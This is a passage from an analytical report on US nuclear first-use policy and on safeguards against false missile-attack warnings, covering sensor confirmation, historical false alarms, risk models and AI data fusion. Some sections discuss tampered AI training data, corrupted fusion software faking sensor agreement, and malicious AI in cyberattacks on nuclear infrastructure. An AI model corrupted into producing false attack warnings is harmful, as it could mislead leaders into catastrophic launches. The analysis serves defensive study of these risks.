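China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles used to provide such evidence, as Mount notes. Filled silos are more ambiguous. In 2021 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, said that China's growing missile force gave it a "de facto first-strike capability". Hans Kristensen replied that this could arguably be said of any nuclear-armed state. Even so, China could use missiles built for prompt retaliation to strike first. If China arms its silos so that it can launch on warning, its own false alarms will become more dangerous, and American officers will have less reason to doubt a false warning of a Chinese attack.

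## The United States debate over no-first-use and sole purpose

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War it threatened first use because Soviet conventional forces in Europe outnumbered NATO's, and it kept the option after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *What is a “Responsible” Nuclear Power?*, Costlow (2023) describes American nuclear policy as remarkably consistent over the decades, although each new administration has given its Nuclear Posture Review its own theme.

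The 2010 review set the terms for later arguments about first use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the Obama administration said it would consider nuclear use only "in extreme circumstances" and would never use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that were meeting their NPT obligations. But it declined to say that deterring nuclear attack was the arsenal's "sole purpose", because it foresaw "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack. It did commit to creating the conditions for a sole-purpose policy, as Brookings' *The vice president’s farewell on nuclear security* recounts.

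### Obama's review in 2016

After visiting Hiroshima in May 2016, Obama considered several changes to nuclear policy before leaving office, and no-first-use was the most ambitious. Secretary of State John Kerry, Defense Secretary Ash Carter and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz all opposed it. Sanger and Broad (2016) reported in *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* that senior advisers feared a pledge would unsettle allies such as Japan and South Korea and embolden Russia and China.

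Obama considered the pledge with only a few months left in office. He never announced a decision, and the idea lapsed when his term ended. Had he made the pledge, his successor could have withdrawn it just as easily.

### Two bills in Congress

That September, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to put the restriction into law. Their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They argued that a nuclear first strike starts a war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to start one. In practice the bill would come close to a ban on first strikes, because Congress has not declared war since 1942.

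The original bill defined a first strike as one made without the president determining that the enemy had already launched a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally. A president who believed a false warning could sincerely make that determination, and the bill would not apply. Later versions instead require the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to confirm to the president that a nuclear strike has taken place. That makes deception somewhat harder, since two more people would have to accept the report. According to Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition supporting the bill, the current version has no Republican co-sponsors in either chamber.

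In January 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed a simpler bill, the No First Use Act. Its operative text is a single sentence: "It is the policy of the United States to not use nuclear weapons first." It makes no exception for a declared war, but it also doesn't define "first" or set a procedure for deciding whether an attack has begun. Neither bill has become law.

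### Biden's sole purpose

Vice President Joe Biden returned to the subject nine days before the Obama administration ended, in a speech published as the White House's *Remarks by the Vice President on Nuclear Security* (2017). He said he and Obama were confident that the United States could deter non-nuclear threats by other means, and believed that "deterring and if necessary retaliating against a nuclear attack should be the sole purpose" of the arsenal.

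The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Biden Announces Reduction in US Nuclear Stockpile, Expresses Support for No-First-Use Policy* treated this as an endorsement of no-first-use. It also said the 2010 commitment was to create conditions for no-first-use, although that commitment concerned sole purpose.

*Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, by Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang (2021), explains the difference between the two policies. A no-first-use pledge restricts when a president may use nuclear weapons, while a sole-purpose declaration states what the weapons are for. If American intelligence reported that North Korea was about to fire a nuclear missile, no-first-use would forbid the president from destroying it with a nuclear weapon. Under sole purpose, the president could order that strike and say the aim was to prevent a nuclear attack.

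The overlap between sole purpose and no-first-use depends on the exact wording. Biden's formula mentions deterring and retaliating, and a pre-emptive strike is neither, so a strict reader could take it as very close to no-first-use. A declaration that the weapons exist "to prevent nuclear attack" would be much looser. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Is the Sole Purpose of U.S. Nuclear Weapons?* also says that small changes in wording matter, and notes that advocates have rarely offered a precise definition or a plan for carrying out the policy.

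The first Trump administration rejected sole purpose. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* said that deterring nuclear attack "is not the sole purpose of nuclear weapons". As a candidate in 2020, Biden repeated his earlier statement on sole purpose and promised, "As president, I will work to put that belief into practice". The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* notes that he also promised to consult the military and allies, which turned out to matter more. A year into Biden's presidency, Mount (2022) observed in *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review* that the president had still not clearly defined sole purpose.

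### From "sole purpose" to "fundamental role"

The Biden administration asked its allies about possible changes in 2021, and the responses were overwhelmingly negative. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were among the governments lobbying against a shift. They were lobbying against no-first-use, but they did not want sole purpose either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*, the pressure came from both Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

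By the spring of 2022, officials were telling reporters that Biden would not keep the promise, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The Nuclear Posture Review published that October describes deterring nuclear attack as the arsenal's "fundamental role", a phrase the Congressional Research Service highlights in its summary. That wording leaves room for other roles, and the U.S. Department of Defense listed three broader ones: deterring all strategic attacks, assuring allies, and achieving American objectives if deterrence fails. It concluded that nuclear weapons must also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

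The review considered both no-first-use and sole purpose, and found that they "would result in an unacceptable level of risk" because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that "could inflict strategic-level damage" (quoted in full by the Los Alamos Study Group). Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, told reporters that the administration would "retain the goal of moving towards the sole purpose declaration" (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The administration left office without making that declaration.

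The formulas differ most in what they would let a president do based on false information. In the table, the supposed attacker is a nuclear-armed rival such as Russia, China or North Korea.

| Wording | Reported biological or conventional attack | Intelligence that a nuclear attack is imminent | Warning that nuclear missiles are in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 review | Nuclear use possible in extreme circumstances | Possible in extreme circumstances | Possible |
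| Biden's 2020 sole purpose | Apparently excluded | Disputed | Possible |
| Markey-Lieu bill, 2016 | Only if Congress declares war and authorises it | Only if Congress declares war and authorises it | Possible once the president decides the enemy has launched |
| Warren-Smith bill | Forbidden | Forbidden | Possible, unless "first" refers to the first explosion |

None of them clearly stops a launch in response to a fabricated missile attack, because the president would believe the launch was retaliation. Under the 2022 wording, the president could also use nuclear weapons in response to the other two kinds of false report without breaking any declared policy. Either bill would prevent nuclear use in both of those cases, as long as the president obeyed the law. Sole purpose would rule it out in one case and leave the other open to interpretation.

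### The alliance objection

The United States promises to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy called extended deterrence. Allies near a stronger neighbour value the possibility of first use because they might lose a conventional war before American forces arrived. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that conventional forces alone were "inadequate to assure many allies".

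Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied to this objection in *The Case for No First Use* (2009). He argued that if the United States pledged no first use, an ally would still have American conventional forces fighting beside it and an American promise to answer a nuclear attack. The ally would lose only the American threat to start a nuclear war on its behalf, which a president might well not carry out because the enemy could retaliate against American cities.

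That is a good reply about what would happen in a war, but assurance depends on what allied governments believe beforehand. The 2021 consultations are strong evidence that many of them would have felt less safe, but weaker evidence that they would have been less safe or could not have adjusted. A government consulted about weakening a guarantee has little reason to welcome the change, whatever it privately thinks the guarantee is worth.

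Opponents also warn that allies who lost confidence might build their own nuclear weapons. According to the 2022 review, extended deterrence gives allies confidence that they can remain secure without such weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Thom Tillis, makes the same argument and names South Korea, Japan, Australia and NATO members as beneficiaries. The bill would express the opinion of Congress without changing policy.

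In August 2021 William Perry and other American former officials and experts responded to this fear in a letter to Japan's political leaders. They asked them not to oppose an American no-first-use policy, and to say that it would not make Japan more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The United States had never given up first use, yet *Thinking Nuclear* (Dalton, Friedhoff and Kim, 2022) found that 71 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. The finding suggests that South Koreans worry about more than the wording of American policy, but it doesn't show that a no-first-use pledge would be harmless, because support might have risen further under a pledge and a government can resist public opinion.

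Sagan also argued that first-use policies encourage proliferation by giving other governments an example to copy. He thought American doctrine had influenced India's decision in 2003 to add an exception for chemical and biological attacks to its no-first-use pledge. If he is right, the American example has also widened the range of false reports that could provoke an Indian launch.

### Threats against non-nuclear attack

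The strategist Keith Payne made the main military objection to a no-first-use pledge in a 2016 essay, *Once Again*. He argued that the pledge would let aggressors attack the United States or its allies with chemical, biological or advanced conventional weapons without fear of nuclear retaliation. The United States has given up its own chemical and biological weapons, so it cannot threaten to answer a chemical or biological attack in kind.

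Both sides cite the 1991 Gulf War. Shortly before the fighting, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter of the strongest possible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, and some Iraqi officials later said that fear of nuclear retaliation had held them back. But Iraq did set fire to the oil fields, despite the same warning. James Baker, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. The bluff may have deterred a chemical attack but not the oil fires. Iraq may equally have had other reasons for not using chemical weapons, including fear that the coalition would march on Baghdad.

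Fetter and Jon Wolfsthal, both former officials in the Obama White House, examined such threats in *No First Use and Credible Deterrence* (2018). They argued that a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and that a president would rarely find nuclear weapons the best answer to a non-nuclear attack. American conventional forces could do most of the same military jobs without breaking the taboo on nuclear use, which also protects the United States. Payne would reply that an enemy need only think nuclear retaliation possible to be deterred, and that a pledge would reduce even that possibility.

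*No First Use* (Gerson 2010) argues that the threat of first use adds nothing to deterrence if adversaries don't believe it, and that if they do, they have reason to fear a disarming strike in a crisis and may put their own forces on hair-trigger alert. A defender of the present policy could answer that a threat can be believable in some situations and not others, so it might deter a biological attack without making Russia expect a surprise strike. But it is much less certain that an adversary under pressure would draw that distinction.

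Gerson also relied on American conventional superiority, a premise that has weakened since he wrote. Elbridge Colby, who now leads the Pentagon's strategy review, predicted in 2014 that Washington might turn to nuclear weapons to "compensate for outright inferiority" in a war over Taiwan (Arms Control Association, 2026). Stronger allied forces could partly restore the premise. Pentagon testimony reprinted in *Documentation 6.2* (2026) describes extended deterrence as the backstop that allies need in order to invest in their own conventional defences. An ally that could stop an invasion unaided would have less need for an American threat to use nuclear weapons.

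### Limited regional options in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Colby told a conference in Omaha that the Pentagon was reviewing its employment guidance and would not publish the result. Employment guidance is the president's instruction to the military about what nuclear strikes to plan for. It can change independently of declaratory policy, which is what the government says in public about when it might use nuclear weapons. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said the same day that declaratory policy had not changed and that the department wanted to expand the president's options, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

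The new options would be limited strikes in a regional war, probably with shorter-range, lower-yield "tactical" weapons. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) lists some weapons that could carry them out, including a bomb and a submarine warhead already in the arsenal. The Navy plans to add a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile by 2032, which the 2022 review had cancelled. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also recommended new air-launched and ground-launched weapons.

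Like Fetter and Wolfsthal, Colby doubts that a president would carry out some nuclear threats. He thinks a president facing a regional war would refuse to order a strike whose consequences were "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". Fetter and Wolfsthal would drop such threats, while Colby would make the strikes small enough that a president might order them.

Liang notes that officials gave little indication of whether the United States would use these weapons first or only in reply. In Senate testimony that September, which Klippenstein (2026) published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Colby described options for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency". That suggests a reply to an enemy's nuclear use, and Correll said the aim was to raise the threshold at which an enemy would consider nuclear use. But a 2022 report that Colby co-wrote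 outside government recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry in a war over Taiwan. His earlier views do not bind the government, and the unchanged declaratory policy permits both first use and retaliation.

A president who may already use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances would therefore have more plans ready for doing so, at a scale that might seem tolerable, even though the policy on when first use is allowed would not change. The president would also find it easier to accept bad advice from an AI system if it recommended one of these limited strikes than if it recommended destroying a rival's society.

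Another part of the review could have the opposite effect. If Colby succeeds in reducing the emphasis on damage limitation, the United States would have less reason to plan a large first strike on a rival's nuclear forces, the kind of strike rivals fear most. Panda told Breaking Defense that the administration was putting off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China simultaneously, but that the United States would not give up the capability against either. Rivals' fear might therefore fall only a little, particularly if they cannot see the new guidance.

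By law, Congress must receive a summary of the change 60 days before new guidance takes effect. On 24 November, without waiting for that summary, Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans. In their letter, reported by Wilkins (2026) in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, they called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction". They argued that leaders might see lower-yield weapons as more usable and that escalation would be hard to control. Kommersant's *В Сенате призвали Пентагон отказаться от ставки на тактическое ядерное оружие* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had refused their earlier request for information about a programme to speed up new weapons.

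### Mistaken war in the argument

Supporters of no-first-use have long argued that it would make war by mistake less likely. Gerson worried about crises partly for this reason, since a country that fears an American first strike may prepare to launch on warning or let more officers order a launch. Warren and Smith said their bill would reduce the risk of miscalculation by an adversary. Both arguments concern the adversary's mistakes, which a no-first-use pledge does the most to prevent, provided the adversary believes it.

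The two camps would have to settle whether a pledge would prevent more expected harm than it caused. Suppose a pledge raised the probability of a major conventional war by a and lowered the probability of a nuclear war by mistake by b. Let C be the harm of the conventional war, N the harm of a nuclear war, and e the probability that the conventional war would turn nuclear. By this rough calculation, the pledge is worth making if bN is greater than a(C + eN).

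Suppose a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as a conventional one, and one in ten of the conventional wars caused by a no-first-use pledge would turn nuclear. A pledge that made conventional war one percentage point more likely would then have to make mistaken nuclear war more than 0.11 percentage points less likely to reduce the expected harm overall. Ten-elevenths of the expected harm from the added conventional wars comes from those that turn nuclear, so the case against the pledge is also largely about nuclear war. More conventional wars could also make false alarms more dangerous, because officers are more likely to believe an alarm when a war is already under way. Nobody has good estimates of how much a pledge would change either risk, which helps explain why the same arguments have recurred since 2009.

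Deliberately manipulated warnings have played almost no part in the public debate. The reported objections in 2016 and 2021 were about allies and adversaries' resolve, and the 2022 review cited non-nuclear threats to justify its decision. Colby came closer to the subject in Omaha, where he said that leaders in a regional war might have very little time and that one side could misread a military move as preparation for a total attack, according to The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*. He used this danger to argue for limited options, but it is at least as good an argument for caution about them, since the other side could also misread a limited strike.

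Concern about AI has developed separately from this debate. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts convened by the Vatican issued the Rome Declaration, which called for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. According to the Arms Control Association, the declaration also recognised the danger of malicious AI in cyberattacks on nuclear infrastructure and recommended reviews to find weaknesses in nuclear forces.

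The 2018 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review counted attacks on warning sensors and nuclear command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify nuclear use. Under that definition, false evidence that a rival had disabled the warning system could have been enough for a president to consider a nuclear response, even without a false report of a missile launch. The 2022 review does not repeat the list, but its exception for "strategic-level attacks" is broad enough to include such attacks.

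## Independent sensors as a check on false attack warnings

If satellites detect what looks like a missile launch, a president's main technical safeguard against a false alarm is to wait for radar confirmation. This rule, called dual phenomenology, requires the two kinds of sensor to agree. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket to an infrared satellite, but it returns no radar echo. Radar can also pick up an echo from the rising Moon, which gives off none of the heat of a rocket motor. The rule works well as long as nothing can fool both sensors at once or corrupt the computers that combine their reports.

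### What each sensor sees, and when

Blair told the NZ Herald that American infrared satellites would detect a North Korean missile within a minute of launch. They can follow the hot exhaust until the motors burn out a few minutes later, and computers use the missile's path to estimate where it is heading. The warheads then coast through space, where they are too cool to be detected by satellites built to spot rocket plumes.

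The United States can usually watch a launch from two or more satellites. Arms Control Wonk (2008) explains that a natural reflection is unlikely to look like a rising rocket from several angles and in successive images. But these satellites all detect infrared light, so a second satellite doesn't satisfy dual phenomenology.

Because the Earth is curved, a radar can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon. A radar can detect a warhead 1,000 km up from at most about 3,400 km away. The main American warning radars are in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. By a rough calculation, the northern radars would first detect a missile from Russia five to ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

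To launch before a missile from Russia lands, the president has to decide by about minute 25. If radar confirmed the attack at minute ten, about 15 minutes would remain, and officers would still have to brief the president. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best after all the checks, compared with the twelve Blair considered typical.

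*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how officers combine the reports in a series of conferences. A signal from one kind of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate it. If another sensor system supports the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. The president joins only at the next stage, a Missile Attack Conference, which requires high confidence that the attack is real.

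*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning, which Strategic Command may since have replaced. (Peter Hayes is not the Peter Hays who wrote about AI in nuclear command.) Under the instruction, commanders rate each kind of sensor green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat could come. Both kinds could therefore be rated green even if only one could detect missiles from some places.

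### Which states have both layers

The United States and Russia both operate warning satellites and a network of radars, but Russia has few satellites. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning* lists four that may have been working in January 2026. Four are probably enough to watch every potential launch area, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) concluded that Russia did not reliably have dual phenomenology, and the satellite count gives little reason to change that judgement. Ukraine also attacked Russia's radars in 2024.

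Experts have disagreed about how dangerous such gaps are. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), by Forden, Podvig and Postol, warned that the decay of Russia's sensors was raising the risk of accidental war. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) judged that the decline was very unlikely to change command procedures in a way that would make a mistake more likely. Officers who know that their satellites are unreliable may discount an alarm from them, but they may also read too much into a radar signal they cannot check.

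China has infrared satellites and large radars, but probably no firm rule that both must confirm an attack. Britain hosts one of the American radars and receives American warning data. Apart from the United States, Russia and China, no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to operate both types of sensor itself.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American missile crews received a warning that a massive Soviet strike was under way. A training simulation had entered the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning centre. The attack looked realistic on the screens because it was designed as an exercise. Officers held a Threat Assessment Conference but took the alarm no further, because the satellite and radar stations reported no missiles.

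On 3 June 1980, American screens again showed Soviet missiles, and the Pentagon woke President Carter's national security adviser (Common Dreams, 2016). The cause was a faulty computer chip. NORAD's equipment continuously sent out test messages that should have shown zero attacking missiles, but the chip inserted other digits. The numbers kept changing, the totals differed between headquarters, and the sensors again showed nothing. The fault recurred three days later. Blair says crews took eight minutes to resolve two alarms, probably those of 1979 and 1980.

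In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was probably false because the United States seemed unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). The satellites had mistaken sunlight and clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov later recalled that he could not be certain until 23 minutes had passed, by which time real missiles would have begun to land.

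Radar correctly tracked the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in January 1995. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, who saw something that resembled a submarine-launched missile. After several minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

A sensor produced a false signal in only one of these cases, in 1983. In the two American alarms, the false attack data came from the computers that processed and passed on the sensors' data. A second kind of sensor would not have helped officers who looked only at their screens, because the screens no longer showed what the sensors had detected. Officers found the error by checking with the sensor stations. In 1995 a rocket really had taken off, so a working satellite could have confirmed the radar's report without establishing what the rocket was for.

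### The estimated risk of a mistaken war

American officers resolved most alarms much sooner. According to the figures that Barrett and colleagues used, they held 999 Missile Display Conferences from 1977 to 1983, between 43 and 255 a year. Only six alarms, about one in 170, led to a Threat Assessment Conference. There are no comparable public figures for later years or for Russia.

Barrett and colleagues used these records to estimate the annual chance that the United States or Russia would launch because its leaders wrongly believed an attack was under way. In their model, war starts only if a false alarm occurs, officers treat it as a likely attack, and a leader decides to launch. They multiplied the yearly rate of alarms by the probability of each later step, then added the results for each possible route to war. Because most of these numbers are uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times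 with values drawn from plausible ranges.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one and that alarm rates had not changed much since 1983. They put the most likely frequency of a serious US-Russian crisis at one in 50 years, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. They also assumed that both countries require confirmation from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but might act on one in a crisis. If that is right, the protection from a second sensor is weakest when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. They acknowledge that experts disagree about what the two countries do.

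| Assumption about calm periods | Average annual risk | Median annual risk | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would never launch on a false alarm | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The wide ranges are more informative than the averages. No leader has launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the probability from a handful of cases without a launch. They began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely. After n cases without a launch, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2), which is still one in twelve after ten cases. They accept that it probably makes some of their numbers too high, but their model also omits many ways a war could start.

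The absence of a mistaken war from 1975 to 2025 rules out little of the range of estimates. If the annual risk had been 2 per cent, the chance of getting through those 50 years without one would have been about 36 per cent. At 7 per cent, it would have been about 3 per cent, so the highest estimates look doubtful.

The model is more useful for comparing reforms. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent if both countries secretly kept their forces off alert half the time, as Podvig proposed. It fell to 0.3 per cent if both credibly moved their missile submarines so far back that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The longer flight time gives officers more time to resolve an alarm but doesn't make alarms rarer.

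The model assumes that false alarms occur at random, which fits alarms caused by faulty chips or sunlight much better than those caused by deliberate deception. On its average assumptions, the two countries are in crisis about 0.16 per cent of the time, so only about one random alarm in 640 would occur during a crisis. But someone who wanted to cause a war could wait for a crisis before creating a false alarm.

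### What independence is worth

Suppose that each of two sensors gives a false alarm in one case out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million cases. Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's errors have a cause that also affects the other, such as a software fault or a corrupted update, which engineers call common-cause failure.

Let p be the error rate of each of two sensors, and s the share of its errors that have a cause common to both. The sensors will err together at a rate of about sp + ((1 − s)p)², where the first term covers shared errors and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide. If p is 0.001 and s is 0.01, that rate is about one in 91,000, roughly eleven times what it would be if the sensors were fully independent.

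| Error rate of each sensor | Share of errors with a common cause | Both sensors wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 1 in 990,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |

A third sensor would barely help if the common cause affected it too. If all three shared 1 per cent of errors, the rate of false warnings would fall only from one in 91,000 with two sensors to one in 100,000 with three.

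The same applies to a single computer system that merges or displays both sensors' data. If it has a one in 10,000 chance of showing a false attack on both, the overall rate is about one in 9,000, and better sensors cannot bring it below one in 10,000. If someone has corrupted the system, the second sensor adds almost no protection, because whoever controls the display can make the two sensors appear to agree.

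Requiring both sensors to agree also increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of real attacks, a system that requires both to detect an attack will miss about 2 per cent. A government that fears losing its weapons in an attack may therefore prefer to act on one sensor.

### What AI fusion changes

The Pentagon wants software that draws on many more sources. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the American military, issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to offer AI that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must show new data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to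 AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence.

The call does not mention nuclear command, and a higher rate of false alarms can be reasonable in missile defence software, because firing an interceptor at nothing is a much smaller mistake than launching a nuclear missile. Hayes shows that American commanders already make this distinction. Their regional warning system is designed for speed and produces more false reports, while warnings to the president must be unambiguous. But the two systems share satellites and a ground station, so a fault in a shared component could affect both.

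Fusion can also make the sensors less independent without any tampering. Traditionally, satellite crews and radar crews each decide whether they see a missile, and someone compares their answers. A fusion model can instead combine both data streams into a single judgement. This can be more accurate, since a faint heat signal and a faint radar echo may together reveal a missile that neither would show alone. But if the model has learned that a radar track usually appears soon after a satellite detection, it might classify radar noise as that track. A false satellite detection would then appear to have radar confirmation.

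Hays worries that automating for speed might also bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report. He compares the danger to events in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

The case for AI is strongest when it works on each sensor's own data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. AI could also look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. A tool that checked for impossible changes in the data might have flagged the chip that failed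 in 1980 within seconds.

If such tools cut each sensor's error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and 1 per cent of errors were still shared, both sensors would err together about once in 990,000 cases. But if using the same model for both sensors raised the shared portion to 10 per cent, they would err together about once in 100,000 cases, and nearly all the benefit of making each sensor ten times more reliable would be lost.

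Developers would find it hard to measure how many errors the satellite and radar models share before an emergency. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there are few examples of early-warning failures, so developers would have to simulate them. If they trained both models on the same simulations, the models could learn the same mistakes. Hruby and Miller add that tampering with training data is often hard to detect until the system makes an error.

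The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to include transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. These would help an analyst find an accidental error. They offer less protection against corrupted software, which could produce a false score or record along with a false attack warning.

### Keeping the checks separate

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that the most important safeguard is to let officers see each sensor's data without going through the system that merges it. The operator at a radar station needs a display that takes its data straight from the radar. Under the instruction that Hayes examined, sensor crews can read their data aloud to the warning centre if the data lines or central computers fail. A corrupted merging system might appear to be working, so crews would need to do this in every serious alarm, even when all the screens agree.

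Separate software for satellites and radars would also help, particularly if different teams wrote it, trained it on different data and updated it at different times. Both programs would still need some common information, such as the expected signatures of enemy missiles. Analog displays and voice lines avoid many software faults, but they carry less information, and a familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking.

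A military could also require both sensor crews to report an attack independently before it considered the AI's judgement, and could allow the AI to cast doubt on their reports but never to replace one. An AI error could then lead the military to dismiss a real attack, but could not by itself produce a false warning. For a country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate, missing a real attack is much less dangerous than acting on a false warning.

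Another human check may come from people the instruction calls "walkers". Hayes thinks they are probably officers who move between consoles during a serious event, comparing what different operators see and clearing up contradictions. He expects AI to take on more of this work. If it did, the warning centre would lose a check that doesn't depend on the network.

In peacetime, operators of the regional system must take two separate actions to send out a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, but a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or war. The second action takes only moments and mainly prevents slips, so dropping it matters less than acting on a single kind of sensor would. But either change would save time by removing a check when false reports are most dangerous.

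Outside experts could test whether the remaining checks are really separate. Hays recommends independent audits and exercises in which specialists try to make the AI fail. The experts would have to test the whole system to measure common-cause failure, because two programs that each pass their own test could still fail together.

The United States also has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, mostly aboard its GPS satellites. They provide a third kind of evidence because they detect the explosion itself, not a rocket's heat or a radar echo. Hays warns that work to modernise them has fallen behind. The sensors can help prevent a mistaken launch only if the president is willing to wait until the reported missiles should have landed.

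## Whether more time defeats deception

A warning of incoming missiles is proved false if nothing explodes when the warheads are due, but there is no set time by which a report that Russia has secretly decided to attack would be proved false.

More time helps most against a brief false alarm, such as one caused by a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds. A fabricated missile attack can pass many checks if the deceiver controls enough of the data, but the deception fails once the predicted impact time passes without nuclear explosions, unless the deceiver can fake those too. A false belief about a rival's intentions or preparations can last for years, even if no one is maintaining it.

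### Minutes for a false alarm, weeks for a false belief

Suppose crews take eight minutes on average to expose a false alarm, which is how long they needed in the two most serious American cases. If the chance of exposing one is the same in every minute, the share exposed within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/8). Crews would expose about 71 per cent within ten minutes and over 99.9 per cent within an hour.

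If a deception about a rival's intentions takes ten days on average to expose, the chance of exposing it is roughly 10 per cent each day. The same formula, with t in days and 10 in place of 8, gives about a 26 per cent chance of exposing it within three days. This assumes that investigators can always find some evidence the deceiver has not touched. If the deceiver has corrupted every channel in 30 per cent of cases, the chance within three days falls to about 18 per cent, and it cannot exceed 70 per cent however long investigators have.

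| Time gained | Transient false alarm | Fabricated missile attack | Deception about intentions | The same, with every check corrupted in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 71% | Uncertain until impact is due | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 hour | Over 99.9% | Exposed if nothing explodes | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 hours | Nearly 100% | Exposed if nothing explodes | 1% | 0.7% |
| 3 days | Nearly 100% | Exposed if nothing explodes | 26% | 18% |
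| 30 days | Nearly 100% | Exposed if nothing explodes | 95% | 67% |

The inputs are guesses. If the average false alarm took 23 minutes to expose, as long as Petrov needed to be certain in 1983, ten minutes would be enough to expose only 35 per cent of false alarms, and an hour 93 per cent. But the contrast between the columns would remain even if the inputs changed much more than that. Crews need two and a half hours to reset a silo's safety switch, which is long enough to expose practically every transient false alarm but only about 1 per cent of the deceptions about intentions.

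A deception that survives investigation also becomes more convincing. Suppose a leader thinks a report of enemy preparations has an even chance of being true. If investigators find nothing wrong with it in 30 days, a leader who trusts every check should be about 95 per cent sure of the report. But if every check is corrupt in 30 per cent of deceptions, the leader should be only 75 per cent sure, and even endless checking would raise that only to 77 per cent. Leaders who forget that their checks may have failed together will therefore grow too confident as time passes.

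### Confirming a nuclear explosion

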